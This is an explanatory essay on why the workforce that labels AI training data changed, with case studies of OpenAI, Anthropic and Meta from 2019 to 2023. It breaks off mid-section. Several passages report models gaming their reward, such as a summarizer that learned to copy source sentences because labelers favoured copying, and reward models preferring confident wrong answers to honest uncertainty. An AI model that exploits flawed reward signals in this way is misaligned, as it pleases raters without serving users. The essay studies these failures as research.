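# Did Rising Model Capability Change Who Labels AI Training Data?

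## Who labels training data, and how to tell why the workers changed

Data labeling, or annotation, is the work of producing the human examples and judgments from which a machine-learning system learns. For large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, this work matters most after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A model that has only been pretrained has learned a lot from that text but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how one such model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a deadline in federal gambling law. Training on labeled data teaches the model to answer the question and stop.

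The people who produce training data have changed since 2019. Labs once relied heavily on crowd workers, who earn a fee per task through an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and have little contact with the researchers. Much of the work then went to managed contractors, who usually earn an hourly wage and are screened, trained and corrected by a lab or an outside vendor. Vendors now recruit doctors, lawyers and engineers, and software does some of the work people used to do. The usual explanation is that models became too capable for each group of annotators in turn. The journalist Josh Dzieza gives a strong version of this explanation in a feature excerpted by Longreads, arguing that any one gig lasts only until machines can mimic it and that people eventually run out of skills to sell.

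Rising model capability surely explains some of the change in who labels training data. But from outside, a lab whose models have outgrown its annotators' skills looks much like one that has found a cheaper vendor, since both replace their old workers with new ones. Telling them apart requires some idea of what the work involves and what we would expect to see if capability were the cause.

### What annotators produce

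A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. Given a request to summarize a contract, for example, the annotator writes the summary a good assistant would give. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce these answers by making each successive token (a word or a piece of one) a little more probable. According to Lambert, the standard recipe around the time of ChatGPT's release used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people.

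Comparisons take less effort. The annotator reads two or more outputs and picks the better one. Some interfaces offer a finer scale, for instance eight steps from "A is far better" to "B is far better" with no room for a tie, though developers commonly boil the result down to a plain choice. They then use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score $r$. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

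$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of being chosen, and a one-point gap means the higher-scored option has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model toward answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. They need the penalty because the score only approximates what people want, and a model optimized hard enough will exploit its flaws. If raters habitually make the same mistake, the reward model can learn it and training can carry it into the assistant's behavior.

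Reward models learn best from comparisons between answers by the current model or a closely related one, so a lab cannot rely on one large batch of comparisons. It needs people available to label in every round of training. Demonstrations stay useful longer because they do not depend on what the current model writes.

A comparison comes without reasons. A rubric supplies them, as a written list of criteria by which someone, or more often a model, scores an answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum,

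$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $s$ the answer's score on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ that criterion's weight. For concreteness, take a physics question whose rubric gives 5 points for stating that total energy stays the same, 3 points for working out the numbers at each stage, and −2 for a common mistake. An answer that states the law, skips the numbers and makes the mistake earns 3 of a possible 8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on checklists of this kind clearly beat training on a single overall rating. The attraction for a lab is that one list can grade thousands of attempts, although Shan and Shao warn that the wording of a criterion can itself change the scores.

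Annotators also write hard questions. If a question has a definite answer, an automatic checker (a program that decides whether an output is correct, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a number with the known answer) can score every attempt, so no person has to judge the answers. Lambert says the main use of human data today, apart from comparisons, is writing prompts and creating tasks at the edge of what models can do.

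### From image crowds to professionals

*If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* (Reuters, 2024) says that, in the years before chatbots, vast teams of low-cost workers, mostly in Africa and Asia, told AI systems whether a picture showed a car or a carrot. Rising capability cannot explain that first move to crowds, because the models of the time could not do the task at all. Buyers needed huge numbers of simple labels at low cost. When language models became the product, labs turned to crowds and contractors who could read and write well. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, told Reuters that the company could get by with undergraduates a year earlier but now had licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes four vendors, Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing,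 recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. By August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor alone was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. The $400 an hour that recruiters were offering attorneys in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) is therefore probably near the top of the market.

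### How a better model can change the workforce

Rising model capability can affect annotators through three separate mechanisms. Discussions tend to conflate them, even though they would have different effects.

The *writing limit* is the point at which annotators' own answers are no better than the model's. Past it, imitating annotators cannot improve the model much and may make it worse. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that systems that learn from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, whereas feedback is much easier to give and does not require a near-optimal performer. Many people who could not write a good sonnet can tell which of two is better. A lab that reaches the writing limit therefore has a reason to stop buying demonstrations from its annotators, but no reason yet to dismiss them, since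 they can still compare answers.

The *judging limit*, the point at which annotators can no longer reliably tell which output is better or correct, is more serious for the worker. Their comparisons then carry little information, so the lab has to find better judges, give its current ones better tools, or find a way to check answers automatically.

*Replacement* means that a model does the annotator's own task as well as the annotator, usually for less money. It requires neither limit, since people who label perfectly well can still lose the work to a cheaper model. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from one dollar to more than ten, and a model comparison less than a cent. By Lambert's account, replacement has been uneven. Models have largely taken over demonstrations. For comparisons, academic experiments find that machine labels do about as well as human ones, yet the leading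 labs still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Lambert sees people as essential for establishing the correct answers by which everything else is measured.

### Causes that need no better model

Price, volume, management quality, new product targets and vendor strategy could each change who labels the data, even if model capability stayed the same.

The price of expertise can change for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes today's trainers as corporate professionals going through layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees in a very bad job market. Some of them would presumably have turned this work down if jobs had been easier to find. The number of labels needed also matters, because the best supplier of a million easy labels is seldom the best supplier of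 five thousand difficult ones, and vendors have a limited number of qualified people. Lambert reports that buyers of mathematics or coding labels must book them weeks ahead.

Management quality is the hardest of these to separate from capability. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions a lab makes before labeling starts, including how many annotators to use, what qualifications to require, how to word the instructions, how to check the results and how to handle disagreements. A lab that replaces a crowd with managed contractors typically changes most of these decisions at once. If the labels then improve, the improvement alone doesn't show whether the new workers were better or the old ones had bad instructions. In the contracts Lambert describes, a lab may spend around $500,000 over six weeks and expect to throw away much of the early batches, while buyer and vendor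 are still working out the task.

A new product target can call for new workers even when the model is weak. A company that wants a medical assistant needs physicians because they know how an assistant should behave in a clinic, and it would need them even if its model were hopeless at medicine. A fair amount of the testimony that models have outgrown their annotators also comes from businesses that profit from that story. Invisible Tech, one of the larger suppliers of trainers, was digitizing menus for the food-delivery company DoorDash before OpenAI approached it in 2022. Its founder, Pedraza, was one of the people who explained to Reuters why AI companies need specialists, and he may well be right.

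### Four questions to put to each case

Several causes can act at once. Four questions help find evidence that would differ depending on which causes were involved.

1. Had the model measurably matched the outgoing workers before the change? This calls for a head-to-head test on the same task. A match that appears only with the next model cannot explain a decision made earlier.
2. What reason did the lab give at the time? People who look back on a decision tend to remember it as part of a trend, so a contemporary paper or memo counts for more than a later interview.
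3. Did a comparable lab avoid the change? If a competitor with an equally strong model kept the same sort of worker and did fine, capability did not force anyone's hand.
4. Did the old workers keep such work elsewhere? A real limit should lower demand for them at every lab with a similar model. If they go on doing the same job for someone else, the reason probably lies with the employer that let them go.

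A single answer rarely settles why the workers changed. Labs keep their measurements private, and a competitor that kept its old annotators may simply have been slow to switch. Several answers that point to the same cause are fairly strong evidence.

### Reading agreement between raters

The judging limit is awkward to measure directly, because developers often have no correct answer against which to grade a comparison. What they can measure is rater agreement: how often two people give the same label, read against the rate that chance would produce. The second half of that definition is easy to skip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual correction, known as Cohen's kappa when there are two raters:

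$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two labeled independently. A value of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. By convention, values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

If two raters agree 60% of the time on a two-way choice with both answers equally common, guessing alone would yield 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. With four equally common options, guessing would yield 25%, so 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 72.1% of two-way picks. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of items and exactly two agreed on 52.54%, which works out to about 57% agreement for an average pair. After correction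 for chance, agreement in both papers comes to about 0.42.

Raw agreement can also mislead when nearly every label is the same. *PairPref* (2026) reports two annotators who agreed 97.75% of the time on one question, but given how often each of them used each label, they would have agreed 97.77% of the time by chance. Their kappa was therefore −0.010. Their high raw agreement came from the ordinary cases and is not evidence that they could spot the exceptions.

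If a comparison has a right answer, agreement between raters also gives a hint of their accuracy. Two raters who are each right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 62.5% of two-way choices, the share on which both are right or both are wrong. If they are near the judging limit and each is right only 55% of the time, they will agree on 50.5%, which an ordinary sample could not distinguish from coin-flipping.

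### What it costs to vote

Weak raters are not useless, since a lab can ask several and pool the results. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* a single annotator's grade had a reliability of 0.571, below the customary floor, while the average of a panel reached 0.802 on a related measure. Majority voting is the simplest version of this. With five raters who are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

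$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 0.90$$

A majority vote of five mediocre raters can match one good rater, but the number needed rises quickly as the raters get worse. A rater who is right 55% of the time is only five points better than chance, and the random noise in a vote share shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so reaching 90% accuracy takes about 165 of them.

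Suppose that each judgment takes ten minutes, that generalists earn $15 an hour, and that a domain expert earns $200 an hour and is right 90% of the time. Generalists are annotators hired without any requirement of professional or academic expertise, while domain experts are hired for a degree, licence or work experience in the subject. The wages are the ends of a range that one vendor quoted to Reuters in 2024, and the accuracies are made up for illustration.

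| Who judges | Right how often, each | Votes for about 90% | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 75% | 5 | $12.50 |
| Generalists | 67% | 13 | $32.50 |
| Generalists | 55% | about 165 | about $410 |
| One expert | 90% | 1 | about $33 |

Generalists are cheaper than experts when their accuracy is 75%, but far more expensive when it is 55%. The two cost the same when generalists are right about two thirds of the time. Doubling the expert's wage to $400 lowers that break-even point only to about 62%, so the result does not depend much on the exact wage.

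A lab's generalist raters might fall from 75% to 55% accuracy over two years because the model's mistakes have become harder to see. If the lab keeps only invoices, someone might notice that reliable labels from the crowd now cost thirty times what they used to, and hire a few experts instead. That person could truthfully say the decision was about cost, even though rising capability caused it. A lab's remark that it switched to save money therefore does not by itself count against the capability explanation. It would if wages had changed and the raters' accuracy had not.

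The calculation assumes that raters make independent mistakes, which is often false. Suppose again that each generalist is right 75% of the time, but that on a fifth of the items they all choose the same confident, well-written wrong answer. On the remaining items each is right about 94% of the time. Five votes now give only 80% accuracy, and adding more votes will not raise it, so the expert is the better choice at any price. These raters also agree with each other about 91% of the time, compared with 62.5% when their errors were independent, so a manager who looked only at agreement would think the labels had improved.

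Errors like this are common. Lambert lists several human biases in comparison data, including a preference for longer answers and for answers that flatter the reader's opinions. Bias is a bigger problem in labels from models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little bias, while machine comparisons have little noise and a lot of bias. If so, asking one model for 165 votes mostly repeats the same mistake.

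### Weighting the workers instead of replacing them

Voting also wastes information, because it counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, describe an alternative in which the model estimates each annotator's skill while it trains on their labels. The method treats the label that an annotator gives to a question with $K$ possible answers as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a blind guess:

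$$\Pr(\text{label is } y) = \beta \cdot m(y) + (1 - \beta) \cdot \tfrac{1}{K}$$

Here $m(y)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$. The annotator's skill $\beta$ runs from 0 for a pure guesser to 1 for a perfect expert, and nobody has to supply it. If a worker's labels often disagree with the pattern the model learns from everyone else's, that worker's $\beta$ falls and their labels count for less.

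Ghiasvand and colleagues tried this on small language models with real crowd labels, in pools that deliberately combined the best and worst workers. On the three datasets with uneven workers, their weighted method won all twelve comparisons, beating the best competitor by an average of 2.9 points. In sorting Wikipedia comments by toxicity, majority voting gave 66.6% accuracy, training on every raw label gave 70.8%, and the weighted method gave 73.1%. Voting did worse than using the raw labels because bad workers could outvote good ones. On a fourth dataset, labeled by trained raters of even quality, the method made no real difference, as one would expect.

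If a mixed crowd contains good judges, a lab that fires the whole crowd has chosen to replace people when it might have sorted them, and the model's ability explains only part of that choice. It is less clear how far this applies to RLHF, where a standard comparison is a two-way choice. The experiments used fixed sets of labels, and their skill estimates were weakest on two-way choices. In one simulated test, a worker who was right 90% of the time received a $\beta$ of 0.28. Weighting also offers little protection against an error that most of the workers share, because the method estimates who is reliable from the pattern in everyone's labels, which includes the shared error.

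## OpenAI and Anthropic choose different labelers, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI began moving from crowds to managed contractors after a model it had trained to summarize text copied it instead. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used RLHF to train a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

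The vendor Scale AI supplied the judgments. OpenAI's software sent Scale a post and four candidate summaries, and Scale sent back the one that a worker had picked. The researchers wrote a few lines of instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers, collected test questions on which those labelers agreed, mixed the tests into its freelancers' work, and dropped the freelancers who did badly. Customers saw none of this process, so to the researchers the workers were effectively a crowd, even though a vendor managed them.

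The labels had to come back quickly. A reward model works best when trained on comparisons of the current model's outputs, so during each run the researchers kept collecting labels and retrained the reward model 19 times. Training paused if too few labels had arrived.

This worked well for style. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. The researchers bought 60,000 comparisons for summaries, and the result was much stranger.

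### How labelers taught a model to copy

The summarizer copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. In a test on 1,024 Reddit posts, with three labelers voting on each, labelers preferred the model's summary to the poster's own 96% of the time. But they preferred the post's first three sentences to the model's summary 55% of the time.

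Sentences copied from an article are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found 26 accurate ones from the copying model, but only 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries by supervised fine-tuning. The instructions told labelers to mark down any summary with information that wasn't in the text and did not mention copying, so they were partly responsible for the copying.

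The researchers doubted that this was the full explanation, because labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. They concluded that there was a "mismatch" between the standard labelers were using and the one the researchers had in mind. Scanning a summary for copied text is very quick, so a labeler who mostly does that gets through more work. The reward model learned the labelers' preference for copied text, and training then led the summarizer to copy.

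To measure the quality of the labels, two of the authors answered 100 questions that five Scale workers had also answered. On Reddit summaries, an author and a labeler picked the same option out of four 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Two authors agreed 61% of the time. After correction for chance, that is a kappa of about 0.17 for an author and a labeler, and 0.48 for two authors. (The body of the paper gives 46% for authors and labelers, but in the appendix's more detailed table 46% is the rate between two labelers.)

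Labelers thus agreed with each other more often than with the authors, as one would expect if many of them shared a habit that the authors lacked. The gap is only about one and a half times its statistical uncertainty, so it is only weak evidence. On happy continuations the pattern reversed: labelers agreed with each other 38% of the time and with the authors 44%. Those labels were about as noisy as the summary labels, yet training on them worked. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, unlike a shortcut that many labelers share.

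Speed also made the problem harder to catch. Scale's test questions used outputs from the original model, so once training had changed the model's style, an attentive worker could have told the tests from real work. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

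One accident shows how little the researchers and labelers could communicate. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward whatever labelers liked least. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model was soon writing nothing else. The researchers were asleep while this happened. Any labeler who saw the output would presumably have known that something was wrong, but had no way to stop the training. The researchers later suggested giving labelers something like the cord in a Toyota factory that lets any worker halt the line.

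### What OpenAI changed in 2020

Several of the same researchers returned to Reddit summaries with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) started from the 2019 mismatch. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company hired about 80 contractors through outside vendors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. It chose contractors over crowdsourcing sites because it wanted a hands-on relationship with its labelers.

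The process went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and only then wrote instructions for everyone else.
2. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these they saw at once which summary the researchers had picked, and why. OpenAI kept the people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
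3. Labelers then worked through large batches on a website that OpenAI had built. They first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. Then they saw the post and compared two summaries on a nine-point scale.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. This let the researchers measure agreement and show people the cases on which they had differed.
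5. The researchers went on doing some comparisons themselves to check each labeler's judgment against their own. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally talked through disagreements by video. They fired the weakest performers.

The researchers worked in batches, retraining the reward model between rounds of labeling, so they had time to look at the labels before using them. Some of the other changes look well suited to reducing copying in particular. Hourly pay removes most of the gain from taking shortcuts, and a labeler who has not yet seen the post cannot check whether a summary copies it, although the researchers' stated reason for that step was to bring out ambiguities in the summary.

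On comparisons between summaries from one of the early models, contract labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the labelers understood the researchers better than the researchers understood one another. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

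These are two-way choices, so after correction for chance, agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 0.17 in 2019 to between 0.46 and 0.54 in 2020. Agreement among researchers went from 0.48 to 0.46. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and different numbers of options. Still, the task does not seem to have become easier for the researchers, so the improvement came from the labelers.

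Labelers' attitudes to copying also changed, at least on Reddit. In 2019, Scale's workers preferred the first three sentences of a post to its author's summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts, though the researchers had by then also removed very short summaries from the data and cut the maximum length. On news articles, the contractors still preferred the first three sentences to the published summary. The researchers reviewed 143 of these comparisons, read the contractors' explanations for the 20 in which they had most strongly favored copying, and decided that the explanations made sense. Thirteen of the 20 published summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. Some of the 2019 preference for copying was therefore probably a fair judgment of bad reference summaries.

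OpenAI made all the changes at once, so it is impossible to tell which helped most. The labeling took thousands of contractor hours and a lot of the researchers' time. Leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not improve the reward model, and leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse. This suggests that the early steps mattered more than the firing, and that even the weaker labels were useful after onboarding. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

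### Contractors for WebGPT and InstructGPT

OpenAI kept this approach for its next projects. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. They hired 10 freelancers from the platform Upwork and 46 contractors from the vendor Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI again paid by the hour, and it checked people's work by hand during a paid trial of a few hours. Labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person had a preference and the other called a tie.

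"WebGPT" attributes the contractors' education to the difficulty of the work. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. GPT-3 had not surpassed people at this task, and before training it could not use the browser at all because it had not learned the format of a valid command.

Judging the answers posed a new problem, since a fluent paragraph about an unfamiliar subject can be wrong in ways a reader won't notice. Nakano and colleagues therefore had the model quote passages from the pages it visited. Labelers marked whether each claim was supported by a reliable quoted source or by common knowledge, then judged which answer was more useful. Because the quotes made answers easier to check, labelers did not have to research the question, and OpenAI did not need experts on every subject.

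WebGPT also provides an early comparison of a model with its own annotators. Labelers preferred the best model's answers to the contractors' demonstrations 56% of the time. This is mild evidence of a writing limit, though the setup favored the model, which wrote 64 answers to each question and had a reward model pick one. The result also gave OpenAI no reason to let the contractors go, because the reward model had learned from their comparisons.

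*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. The model had to handle whatever customers typed, including sensitive requests. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale wrote its demonstrations and ranked its outputs. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured how well candidates spotted sensitive content, how often they ranked answers as the researchers did, and how well they wrote replies to sensitive requests. OpenAI kept the team small so that it could communicate more easily with contractors who were doing the job full-time.

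The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test and used only for evaluation, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures don't measure how well either group agreed with the researchers, and the unscreened group may have had easier comparisons, since evaluations often compare a strong model with a weak one. But they provide no evidence that screening produced more consistent labelers. The two groups also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The case for screening rests on the need to handle sensitive material, which was a requirement of the new product.

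### Anthropic keeps Mechanical Turk

About a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic described its own assistant, which had 52 billion parameters, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). About 80% of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both this paper and OpenAI's 2019 paper, so Anthropic presumably knew the risks of using crowdworkers.

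Anthropic's workers held open-ended conversations with the model. At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw two replies, and picked the better one to continue with. Anthropic invited US-based workers with Amazon's "master" qualification, then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific, who together had produced about 80% of the data at that point. It read their conversations and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied, without checking whether they made good choices between replies.

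The researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies. Writing was also much easier to assess by eye. Choosing good writers also suited the design, because the workers supplied the questions as well as the labels, and dull questions give the reward model little to learn from, however accurate the labels are.

Anthropic also left "helpful" and "harmless" largely undefined and told workers to use their own intuitions. It considered diverse data very valuable and hoped that diversity, plus the wisdom of the crowd, would be about as worthwhile for the effort as a smaller dataset with more checking. OpenAI had used its chat room to teach people what counted as a good summary, but Anthropic used the Slack channel for its chosen workers to hear about pay and technical problems. When workers reported that one version of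 the model was slow, for example, Anthropic raised the pay for it.

Anthropic's researchers and workers made the same choice in only around 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons, an agreement of about 0.26 after correcting for chance. The authors suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because the reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the data as a whole.

| Project | Who judged | Agreement with researchers | Agreement between labelers |
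|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Scale AI's freelancers | 38% of four-way choices (0.17) | 46% of four-way choices (0.28) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | About 80 contractors | 73–77% (0.46–0.54) | 72% (0.44) |
| Nakano and colleagues | 56 contractors | 74% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors | No overall figure | 72.6% (0.45) |
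| Bai and colleagues | Mostly Mechanical Turk | About 63% (0.26) | No figure |

The numbers in parentheses are corrected for chance, on the assumption that guessing gives 25% for four-way choices and 50% for the rest.

Training still worked, and workers clearly preferred the RLHF models to the model Anthropic had started from. The same workforce had labeled the reward model's training data, so this could in principle be another case of a model pleasing its labelers, but there was also evidence that didn't depend on these workers. The larger models generally did better on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after RLHF. The reward model also picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had built to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Meta later considered the comparisons published by both labs good enough to include in the training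 data for Llama 2.

Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned only from the workers. One would expect this if many of the workers' mistakes were independent. The main training set had about 140,000 comparisons, and a model fitted to that many labels can average out much of the noise, much as a majority vote does. This would help explain how such noisy labels can produce a good assistant.

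As with OpenAI's summaries, shared mistakes went uncorrected. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links, which are among the easiest falsehoods to check. In all of its worst errors on the separate test set, the reward model scored a polished but subtly wrong answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In one case it gave a much higher score to an account of American elections that put the total number of electors at 270, which is the number needed to win.

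Anthropic's instructions also caused problems. To collect harmlessness data, researchers asked workers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful reply at each turn. The resulting data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a dangerous request, and some early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Better labelers would have produced much the same data under the same instructions.

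### Early signs of a judging limit

Even so, models may already have been becoming hard to judge. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's researchers, who measured how often they agreed with each other on which of two summaries was better. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest type of comparison, between the Reddit author's own summary and one from a model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. Agreement was 73% when both summaries came from a supervised model, and about 65% on the hardest type, when both came from a single RLHF model.

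If every pair has a right answer and the researchers' mistakes are independent, each researcher's accuracy fell from about 89% on the easiest pairs to 77% on the hardest, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. Stiennon and colleagues also found that researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Some of that agreement might be politeness, but discussion helps most when people have overlooked something or are weighing things differently, and much less when nobody can tell which answer is better.

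One of their difficult examples is a post by a bride-to-be who is anxious about shopping for a dress. One summary describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses, which she never quite wrote. The other accurately reports her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law but leaves out most of the post. Four workers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the incomplete one. A more skilled reader would face the same trade-off, and a rule about which fault is worse would help.

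It is also unclear how much of the fall from 73% to 65% is due to better summaries. RLHF tends to make a model's outputs less varied, so two summaries from an RLHF model may be harder to rank simply because they are more alike.

Anthropic's reward model became less accurate when Bai and colleagues tested it only on pairs in which both answers scored highly, and its accuracy fell further as they raised the score threshold. They offer three possible reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the dataset contained few excellent answers to learn from, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of the earliest model's answers, 70% on answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% on answers from the RLHF models.

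Only the explanation about ability concerns a limit on judging, and it applies to the reward model at least as much as to the workers. Anthropic also trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest model, and another on the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture, so their choices between better answers, though harder to predict, still carried useful information. Anthropic cautions that its workers had probably improved over the project, which may account for part of the gain.

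Factual errors were a more serious problem. Asked about the origin of the word "gaol", Anthropic's assistant gave a fluent answer with small errors that the researchers thought most readers would miss without a reference book. They warned that people stop penalizing errors once the errors become subtle enough. This judging limit already applied to some questions in 2022, but it was a limit on what a person could check unaided in a few minutes, and WebGPT had already shown one way around it by quoting its sources. The assistant had also not surpassed its labelers in general, since it told the researchers that five is greater than seven.

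Comparisons with human writing are less dramatic than they look. OpenAI's labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit originals about 70% of the time, or 65% after allowing for the model's longer summaries. But Reddit users wrote the originals to sum up their own posts, and they were neither paid nor trained to do it well. OpenAI cautioned that these were not the best summaries people could write and that its models had probably not reached human level. Anthropic compared its assistant with professional writers it had hired on Upwork, and workers preferred the assistant 56% of the time. The researchers thought many of the writers' questions were too easy to be informative.

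### Why OpenAI moved to managed contractors

OpenAI changed labelers between its 2019 and 2020 projects, before any model had matched the outgoing workers. Their job was to choose between summaries, and OpenAI had not tested a model against them on that task. The model they judged was a weak writer, and most of the summaries it wrote in its own words contained errors. Labeling went wrong even though a careful reader could still spot these problems. The results that might suggest a writing limit all came later.

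The reasons OpenAI gave at the time also concern managing labelers. Ziegler and colleagues called data quality the limiting factor in their experiments, said the fast turnaround had made quality worse, and planned to switch to batches. A year later, the company wanted closer contact with its labelers. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues said they kept their team small for the sake of communication and screened its members because of sensitive content. Stiennon and colleagues worried about tasks on which people can't easily evaluate a model's output, but as a subject for future research.

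Anthropic's experience is strong evidence that OpenAI could have kept using platform workers, but weaker evidence that it could have kept its 2019 arrangement. Anthropic had read its workers' conversations, dropped the general and international Mechanical Turk pool after spot-checks suggested lower quality, and relied on a core group of regular workers it could reach on Slack. In some ways this group was smaller and more familiar than OpenAI's 80 contractors. The main difference was that OpenAI taught its labelers to judge as the researchers did, whereas Anthropic chose people who wrote well and let them use their own judgment.

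OpenAI kept using Scale, whose freelancers had rewarded copying in 2019. Scale was one of three labeler suppliers for the 2020 project, along with Upwork and Lionbridge, and it also supplied labelers for InstructGPT. OpenAI has not published whether any of the same individuals returned, but its continued use of Scale suggests that the 2019 workforce did not simply lack the ability.

Capability probably did matter in a less direct way. Labelers have a fairly simple job when a model can only continue a story cheerfully. Once models could attempt a cited answer or an arbitrary customer request, a single comparison could take ten minutes, and a misunderstanding between researchers and labelers could waste more work. That is a good reason to want labelers who will stay for months and ask questions, but a weak reason to want greater expertise, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have sought. About 85%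 of the 21 contractors who answered a survey for the 2020 project already had a degree, so using graduates for WebGPT was not a change. On InstructGPT, the researchers generally told labelers to skip any evaluation for which they lacked the expertise.

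## Meta finds its model writes as well as its annotators, 2023

Meta provides the clearest published case of a writing limit. In the first half of 2023, its researchers were turning Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, into an assistant that could rival ChatGPT. They paid vendors for both demonstrations and comparisons. They found that the model's own answers often seemed about as good as the demonstrations, so they stopped buying demonstrations and focused on comparisons.

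Meta's researchers had no published recipe. Thomas Scialom, who led the work, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that the team had no idea whether it would need 100,000 annotations, a million or ten million. According to *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the researchers started with public collections of questions and answers, many of which lacked variety and quality. They set aside millions of these examples and used a smaller number produced by their own vendors, and the model improved notably. Data from different vendors also led to markedly different models.

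The researchers then compared the annotators' answers with the fine-tuned model's by hand on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were "often competitive". They stopped collecting written demonstrations at 27,540, having found that tens of thousands were enough for a good result. Over 14 weekly batches they collected 1,418,091 comparisons.

### What the 180 examples can support

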